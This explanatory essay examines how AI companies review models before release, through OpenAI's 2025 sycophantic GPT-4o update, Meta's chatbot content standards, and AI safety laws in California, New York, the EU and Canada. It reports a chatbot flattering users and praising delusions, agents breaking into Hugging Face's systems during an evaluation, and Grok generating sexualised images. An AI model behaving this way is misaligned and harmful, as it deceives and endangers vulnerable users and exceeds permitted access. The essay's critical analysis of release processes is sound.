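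| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating false things) more to track progress.

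A reviewer could easily have found the gap by going through OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and asking which test covered each instruction. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Testing for sycophancy wasn't new, since Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

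### How the testers lost the argument

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies from one of these, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

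OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never made it into the formal test results. The testers would then have had much more than a vague feeling, but the people making the decision might not have known it.

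OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the biggest mistake appeared to be letting the tests and the A/B results overrule the testers.

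That seems right, but OpenAI could have waited a week and asked the testers for examples, rather than launching immediately or abandoning the update. A tester who says a model feels wrong can usually point to a few replies that caused the feeling, and someone else can then check how often the model writes similar replies.

### Four days in public

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law cites a user who reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and whom ChatGPT praised for speaking their truth.

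On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback removed the worst version but didn't solve the problem, because that earlier version, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

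Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show why average ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm. They don't measure the damage from HH, which was public for only a few days, and nobody can be sure how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT.

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test that gave 10,000 users the new version would include about seven such people. An update could double that number to 14 without visibly changing the average rating, and some of those people might give the chatbot a thumbs-up because it agreed with their delusions. OpenAI also wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had no other way to identify them.

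Even the finding that people returned more often to HH was ambiguous. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful. Still, a company with that result shouldn't treat more frequent use as clear evidence that an update is better.

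In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the rollback, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people soon find tiresome, but less with dependence, because someone who talks to a companion chatbot for five hours every night may still be very satisfied with it after a year.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It would act on imperfect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers.

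OpenAI did build tests for sycophancy, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives scores for fixed sets of messages, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are large improvements, but the results may overstate them because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training.

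OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further work from October 2025. With help from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reduced poor replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. It also added evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, which was among the areas missing from the April release process.

But a new test covers only concerns that someone has found a way to measure. OpenAI also promised to act on concerns it had no good test for, and there is much less public evidence that it does this.

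The closest case is "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT have erotic conversations. Altman announced the feature in October 2025, and OpenAI delayed it twice before shelving it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed it, with one adviser warning of a "sexy suicide coach".

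People's concerns clearly mattered here, but OpenAI's age check had also performed badly, mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so up to 12 million could have got through. Investors objected as well, and they have far more influence over a company than its testers do. The Decoder also reported that when OpenAI postponed the feature earlier that month, it said it wanted to concentrate on other products first. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the advisers would have prevailed if the test results had been good and investors had been enthusiastic.

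The delay to GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle the question either. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity, but OpenAI already tested for hacking ability and treated it as a potential reason to stop.

Commercial pressure on the promise grew soon after OpenAI made it. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly because it brought people back every day, so a team trying to reach this goal would have a reason to favour a similar version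 in future.

Overall, OpenAI has done what it promised on testing, but there is no public example of it blocking an update with good scores purely because testers were uneasy. The lack of an example is weak evidence that it broke the promise, because companies rarely announce updates they decide not to release. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes, and asked who had authorised the April release and what performance the company had required.

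In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). California's attorney general sued the company in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). These actions may eventually show whether OpenAI ignored its testers again, but neither proves that it did. The company could answer the question itself by publishing how many launches its testers objected to each year, how many of those it delayed and how many it released unchanged.

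### Should testers have a veto?

A veto would be stronger than OpenAI's promise. If the expert testers collectively thought something was wrong with a model, the company would have to convince them otherwise before launching it. Under the promise, management still weighs the testers' opinion against everything else, roughly as it did in April 2025.

The argument for a veto is that when testers feel uneasy but can't explain why, OpenAI should find the reason before release. It employs these testers to notice what its measurements miss. If it overrules them whenever the measurements look good, they can affect the decision only when the measurements already show a problem, which is when they are least needed.

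If testers could veto a release over vague unease, they could block anything. Someone will dislike almost every change to a familiar product, and a tester who has worked on one personality for months may be especially attached to it. A veto could even block a safer model. GPT-5 was less inclined to validate delusions, but a tester who valued ChatGPT's warmth could have sincerely said that the new model felt off. Colleagues who wanted to launch would also put pressure on testers with a veto, who might start to keep quiet about minor doubts.

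A company can meet most of this objection by limiting how long a vague concern can delay an update. Suppose a majority of the testers can hold an update for five working days without giving a reason. In that time, they have to find example replies and describe who those replies could hurt. The hold ends if they can't do this; otherwise, the company has to test for the problem or fix it.

It also matters whether the veto belongs to the group or to each tester. If ten testers each independently objected to 10% of good updates, and any one of them could stop a launch, they would stop about 65% of the good updates (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real testers talk to each other and share opinions, so the figure would be lower, but the company would probably still abolish the veto within a few months.

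### How much a flag should count

A calculation with invented figures can help in judging whether a flag is worth a delay. Suppose that 5% of 4,000 updates have a serious fault such as extreme sycophancy, and that the testers, as a group, flag 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. They would flag 120 of the 200 faulty updates and 380 of the 3,800 sound ones, so 24% of the 500 flagged updates would be faulty.

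An A/B test can also measure how much users like the update. If users like faulty updates as much as sound ones, a good result leaves the chance of a fault at 24%. If they like faulty updates more because those updates flatter them, a good result slightly raises that chance. For example, if 90% of faulty updates and 75% of sound ones get good results, then 108 of the flagged faulty updates and 285 of the flagged sound ones do well, and the chance of a fault rises to about 27%.

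| Evidence about the update | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| Testers don't flag it | 80 | 3,420 | 2% |
| Testers flag it | 120 | 380 | 24% |
| Flag, then a good A/B result (80% of faulty, 80% of sound) | 96 | 304 | 24% |
| Flag, then a good A/B result (90% of faulty, 75% of sound) | 108 | 285 | 27% |
| Flag, then a pass on a test for the fault (10% of faulty, 90% of sound) | 12 | 342 | 3% |

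The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the update is faulty, the A/B result doesn't depend on whether the testers raised a flag. Oddly, with the figures in the fifth row, a poor A/B result would lower the chance of this fault from 24% to 11%, because sycophantic models rarely get poor A/B results.

OpenAI treated the good A/B result as a reason to discount the testers' concern. That would have made sense only if sound updates were more likely than sycophantic ones to please users. A test of sycophancy itself would have been far more useful. In the last row, an update that passes such a test has only a 3% chance of being faulty, even if testers flagged it, so a reasonable company could launch it.

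A 24% chance of a fault doesn't mean the company should cancel the update, since roughly three out of four flags are false alarms. But if a week's delay would be enough to find any fault, the delay is worthwhile when launching a faulty update would do more than about four times as much harm as waiting. Extreme sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users easily meets that condition.

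The delays would also be rare. These testers flag one update in eight, so at five major updates a year they would delay one about every 19 months. A company that changed its model every week would face six or seven delays a year and would need a quicker procedure.

The answer depends heavily on how well the testers distinguish faulty updates from sound ones. If they flagged 30% of sound updates instead of 10%, a flag would raise the chance of a fault only to about 10%. If they flagged faulty and sound updates equally often, a flag would not change the chance at all. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its testers' record, and the April case is famous because they were right. If they had objected to five earlier updates that turned out fine, the public would probably never have heard about those objections.

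### Meta's chatbot standards

As checklist advocates recommend, Meta wrote down what its chatbots could say and asked people from different departments to approve the document. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed that the approved document allowed such chats.

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It ran to more than 200 pages, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story carried by Global News. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved it.

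The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had considered what to forbid and had chosen an indefensible limit. Chatbots could also state falsehoods if they added that the material was untrue, and could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

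The document was detailed enough to cover how a chatbot should respond to a request for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The chatbot could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish. A document can contain hundreds of careful distinctions like this and still get the most important question badly wrong, and its length may make the mistake harder for a busy reviewer to find.

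Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualised children, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone said the company hadn't revised other passages Reuters had raised, and Meta declined to provide the new version.

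Calling the passages an error doesn't explain how they got past so many reviewers. Perhaps reviewers in each department checked only the part they knew about, or some approved the document without reading all of it. Meta hasn't given enough information to tell. Either way, the reviewers' signatures gave the rules undeserved authority.

### Staff who objected at Meta

Some people at Meta had seen problems with romantic chatbots well before the Reuters report. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company. The state alleges that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations.

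Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) quotes several of the messages. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that he didn't think it was "advisable or defensible" to create romantic characters under 18 for adults. Meta's global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block them. That March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that Meta's generative AI leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

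Meta accuses the state of "cherry-picking", and Stone points out that the same documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and stop adults from creating underage characters for romance. The filing cites no messages from Zuckerberg, so the claims about his decisions come from other people's accounts. It also doesn't establish that the staff who objected had reviewed the content standards.

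Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 while it worked on a new version. By October it had added supervision to the Meta AI app that lets parents see the topics their children ask about, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Staff had reportedly lost the argument over parental controls about two and a half years earlier. Seeing topics gives parents much less control than being able to turn the chatbot off.

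### Judgement against numbers, or staff against managers?

The cases seem to support opposite conclusions. People at OpenAI noticed a fault that the metrics didn't show. Meta's reviewers approved a harmful rule, and a simple count of how often chatbots had romantic conversations with children might have alarmed someone.

But metrics could have failed at Meta too. If the company had tested whether its chatbots' replies complied with the standards, a chatbot that flirted with a child would have passed, because the standards permitted it. Every evaluation of behaviour needs a person to decide what counts as a good answer, and a high score against a bad standard is worse than no score, because it reassures people. Meta's plans to automate most of its risk reviews make such mistakes more dangerous, since software applies a bad rule to every product.

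Some employees at both companies also raised concerns and were overruled. OpenAI overruled them because the metrics were good. At Meta, if the filing is accurate, senior managers who wanted fewer restrictions overruled them. Giving reviewers more discretion would have helped at OpenAI, but whether it helped at Meta would have depended on which reviewers got it, because the people who approved the standards were also reviewers.

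Meta deleted the passages within about two weeks of receiving questions from Reuters. It had no new research or test results, but people outside the company were about to read the passages. A company could get some of the same effect by showing its rules for children to a few paediatricians, teachers and parents before approving them. It could also ask each reviewer to name the three examples they would least like to see in a newspaper, which is hard to do without reading the document.

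The two scandals show how judgement and metrics can each fail, but they can't establish how often either does. Both became public because the outcome was bad, and there is no comparable record of the times when a tester's worry was groundless or a committee prevented serious harm.

### A rule for disagreements

Before looking at any results, a company should decide what it will do when its reviewers and its scores disagree. Otherwise people will be tempted to trust whichever supports the launch. The following rule allows a release only if the reviewers approve it and the scores pass.

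| Scores | Reviewers | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No concern | Launch in stages, with a limit that triggers withdrawal |
| Good | Concern | Hold for a fixed period and test for the specific concern |
| Bad | No concern | Don't launch until the product passes; if the test is faulty, repair it and run it again |
| Bad | Concern | Don't launch; fix both problems and check them separately |

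When scores are good but a reviewer is worried, the company should first check whether any existing test would have detected the problem. In April 2025 no test would have, so the good scores should have counted for very little. If a suitable test exists and the model passes it comfortably, the company can usually launch. If nobody can build a test in time, an executive who isn't responsible for the launch date should decide whether to launch and, if the answer is yes, write down why the concern isn't serious enough to stop the release.

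Suppose users rate the companion chatbot's line about being lonely highly and all three safety tests are within their limits, but the head of customer support objects because some users write that they can't sleep. Under the rule, the company holds the launch, removes the line for half of its trial users, and compares how many people in each group are still sending messages at 2 a.m. If the line keeps people awake, their high ratings don't justify keeping it.

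Bad scores need a firmer response, because reviewers can easily explain away a result that blocks a launch. Suppose the chatbot offers a crisis helpline in only 96% of relevant replies, below its limit of 98%. The reviewers read the failures and see that the marking software has missed several helplines written in Spanish. That justifies repairing the software and marking every reply again, including those it had passed, but it doesn't justify accepting 96% as close enough. It is also suspicious if the team inspects the marking software only when a product fails.

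People are most likely to become careless when scores are good and reviewers raise no concerns. In the invented calculation, about 2% of the updates that testers don't flag are still faulty. A lack of objections is also reassuring only if reviewers had time to look and could object without damaging their careers. Meta's standards had an impressive list of approvals, and a company using this rule would have put them in the first row of the table. An outsider should therefore check a sample of these easy cases, especially when a product is for children.

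When both the scores and the reviewers are negative, hardly anyone will argue for an immediate launch. The danger comes later, when the team has fixed the failed test and wants to treat the matter as closed. If the reviewers were concerned about something else, the product now passes the test but their concern is still unresolved.

The rule needs one exception, because a hold leaves the current version in use and that version may be worse than the new one. If an update stops a chatbot from giving out instructions for self-harm but a tester finds its tone rather cold, waiting could do more harm than launching. The company should compare the new version with the current one, and release an urgent fix separately if it can. OpenAI did something similar when it changed ChatGPT's system prompt on Sunday night instead of waiting for the full rollback.

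A company should keep a record of every flag, including those it overruled, and check a few months later which updates caused trouble. After enough launches, it could replace the invented 60% and 10% with its own figures. If its testers are wrong nine times out of ten, it can shorten the holds or train the testers better. If they are right half the time, managers who keep overruling them will need to justify doing so.

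## What do laws and standards require before release?

As of December 2026, California and the European Union (EU) require large developers to explain how they assess severe risks, but none of the main laws on frontier AI sets a score that a model must reach before release. The company normally decides whether to release a model, and regulators mostly act afterwards.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks for | In force in December 2026? | Can it stop a release? |
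|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Written reasoning and summaries of assessment results | Yes | Only through the developer's own framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same companies | Much the same | No; from 1 January 2027 | Much the same |
| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Both measurements and reasoning | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
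| Digital Services Act (EU) | Very large online platforms | Written risk assessments | Yes | Not by itself, but some assessments must come before deployment |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU) | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | Written reasoning | No; from 2 December 2027 | Not by itself, but it must come before first use |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (international) | Nobody | Written reasoning | Available since 2025 | No |
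| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal departments | Answers that produce a score | Yes | No score is a fail, but a high one brings stricter conditions |

### California makes companies keep their own rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, as the leading companies already did voluntarily.

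The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews all of this when it decides to deploy a model. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model, which it can do in a system card.

The law doesn't name a test or a passing result. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law's numbers determine who must comply and which harms count. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. The companion chatbot could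 harm thousands of lonely people in separate incidents, which this definition wouldn't cover.

No state official has to approve a release. But a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so a company whose framework promises not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards now has a legal duty to keep that promise. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

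This approach gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Companies can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish and justify a material change. A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later.

### Checking that companies comply

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. California trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies verify what the companies claim. The law is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later. One of the writers now works for the state office that receives incident reports and another works at Anthropic, so they know the subject well but aren't detached from it.

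A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still consider some basic questions open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

Verification is the weaker part of the system. Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

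SB 53 gives investigators some sources of evidence. Companies must justify anything they redact and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for these summaries. The law also protects employees who manage such risks if they report a violation.

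An investigator could use this material to check each promise in a framework. If a company promised to have outsiders test each model, the investigator could ask for the testers' report and compare its date with the release date. The state wouldn't have to run any tests itself, but it would learn only whether the company followed its procedure, not whether the procedure was good.

The duty to report incidents has proved narrow. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The public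 learned the details of the attack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

Outside auditors could fill part of the gap. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the campaign group Transparency Coalition says they should work like accounting firms, verifying both safety protocols and legal compliance. In August 2026 California's legislators backed a bill for independent bodies to examine companies' safety claims, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. Because the scheme is voluntary, the companies that most need checking are the least likely to take part.

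### New York's law starts in January

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

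The law firm Davis Polk explains that New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as California does. The two states also use the same revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

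The most important difference may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. If that office required each framework to include numerical limits or explain their absence, New York could demand much more than California.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a good reason not to put a benchmark score in a statute, since models may saturate the benchmark before the law takes effect. It is a weaker reason for a company not to publish limits of its own, because the company can update them at any time.

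### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, describes how to do this in its safety and security chapter.

A company that signs the chapter agrees to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. It normally does this by defining measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and it must leave a safety margin in case the risk is higher than its tests show. It then compares the model with these criteria. If the risk is too high, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced it to an acceptable level.

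Before placing the model on the market, the company sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report covers the tests and safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

This last requirement would improve almost any reflective checklist. The companion chatbot's team might write, "Our case assumes that nearly all users are adults. It fails if more than 2% are under 18." The team would then have a number to monitor after launch and a reason to find out its users' ages.

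Of the rules here, the code comes closest to a release gate that uses both measurement and judgement. But the company chooses the tiers and the margin, and decides whether the model passes. The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it before release.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply with the Act. Only an official European standard can create a legal presumption that a company has complied, and the Commission hadn't yet requested one for these models. But the underlying rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act lets it order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

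### Grok and the missing assessment

The EU's Digital Services Act can require an online platform to assess risks before it adds a feature. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X over its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, which people had used to produce sexualised images of women and children.

The European Commission is investigating whether X met its duty to send the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying Grok functions with "a critical impact on X's risk profile" (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, which the Commission said "seem to have materialised". According to Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026), X's general duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks come from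 Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act.

Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok then generated at least 23,000 such images. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in its reports because Grok was either part of X's service or a related system.

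A written assessment is of little use if the company can leave out the riskiest feature. Asking a specific question, such as "Will Grok undress a real person in a photograph?", might have prevented a great deal of harm here. A tester could have answered it in minutes using photographs of consenting adults.

The case was still undecided on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* notes that opening an investigation doesn't prejudge the outcome, so X may still show that it complied. But the duty to assess a feature in advance didn't prevent the images, and fining X years later wouldn't remove them.

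The Commission also judges the quality of assessments. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, it preliminarily found that Meta hadn't properly assessed the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's first four annual reports had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that would be €6 billion, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

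The EU now has a simpler rule for cases like Grok, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A ban is better than a score or a discussion when nobody could reasonably defend the harm, though Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new rule more than enforcement of the old one.

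### The fundamental rights assessment and its delay

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is the closest thing in EU law to a compulsory reflective checklist. Under the version adopted in 2024, an organisation must complete it before first using certain high-risk AI systems. It must write down:

- how, how long and how often it will use the system
- who is likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer
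- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation then notifies a national regulator of the results, but doesn't need permission to proceed. The duty applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers a city council that uses AI to sort job applications, but usually not a private employer that uses the same software. The companion chatbot's makers would probably be exempt too.

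None of this applies yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, 16 months after the Act's general start date. One reason was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

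The delay also affects a rule much closer to quantitative sign-off. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The developer chooses the thresholds, which must suit the system's purpose.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendments mostly delayed the rules without fixing the Act. The delay is useful if the missing standards arrive, but until the rules start, a council doesn't have to complete this assessment before it uses AI to reject someone's application.

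An organisation that doesn't want to wait can use ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 international guidance on AI impact assessments. It suggests when to do an assessment and what to record, including the system's data, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and its likely benefits and harms to people. It also advises organisations to set their own thresholds for sensitive uses that need closer review. This is a good starting point for a team with no process of its own, but it contains recommendations rather than requirements, so no organisation can fail it.

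### How Canada turns answers into a score

Canada's federal government makes departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels:

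| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A higher level brings stricter requirements for things like outside review and human involvement in decisions.

Suppose a department is building a system to help decide benefit claims. This example is invented, but the scoring is real:

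1. The risk answers earn 93 of 169 points, or 55%. This is Level III.
2. The safeguards earn 62 of 77 points, or 80.5%, which qualifies for the deduction.
3. The risk score falls to 93 × 0.85 = 79.05 points, or 46.8%. The system is now at Level II.

If the rule means 15 percentage points rather than 15% of the score, the result is 40%, which is also Level II. But if the department had earned 61 points for safeguards instead of 62, it would have scored 79.2% and the system would have stayed at Level III. One point can change how much human involvement the rules require, but it makes little difference to someone whose benefits the system wrongly stops.

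Any scoring system with levels has boundaries like this, but the score also has advantages. Every department answers the same questions, and nobody has to argue with a manager about whether a system deserves closer review. Departments must also complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes live, and publish the final results.

However, the total can hide a serious problem in one area. The questions about impact, which cover rights, health and income, are worth at most 52 points, while those about data are worth 55. A system with the worst possible impact answers and no other risk points would score 31%, which is only Level II. A real system would score points elsewhere, but it would need 35 more points to reach Level III. Legara and colleagues chose not to combine their readiness checks into one score for much the same reason.

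The treatment of unknown answers is worse. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer. This is cautious for safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a protection it can't confirm, but it can understate risks. If the invented department didn't know the answers to questions that would have added 9 points, its score would fall from 93 to 84, or 49.7%, and the system would drop to Level II without any deduction for safeguards. A better rule would give unknown risks the highest score until the answer is known.

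Scores from different years may not be comparable either. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had only 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the scoring method has also changed. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* records an early criticism that the score is open to interpretation.

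The published answers can be more informative than the total. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system used in employment insurance. The department had to describe how it would keep the system to its intended purpose. It first wrote that strict adherence to government guidelines was "crucial", which is almost uninformative. It then explained that staff manually check random claims where the system expects no change in benefits, so an outsider can ask how many claims they check and how often they find a mistake.
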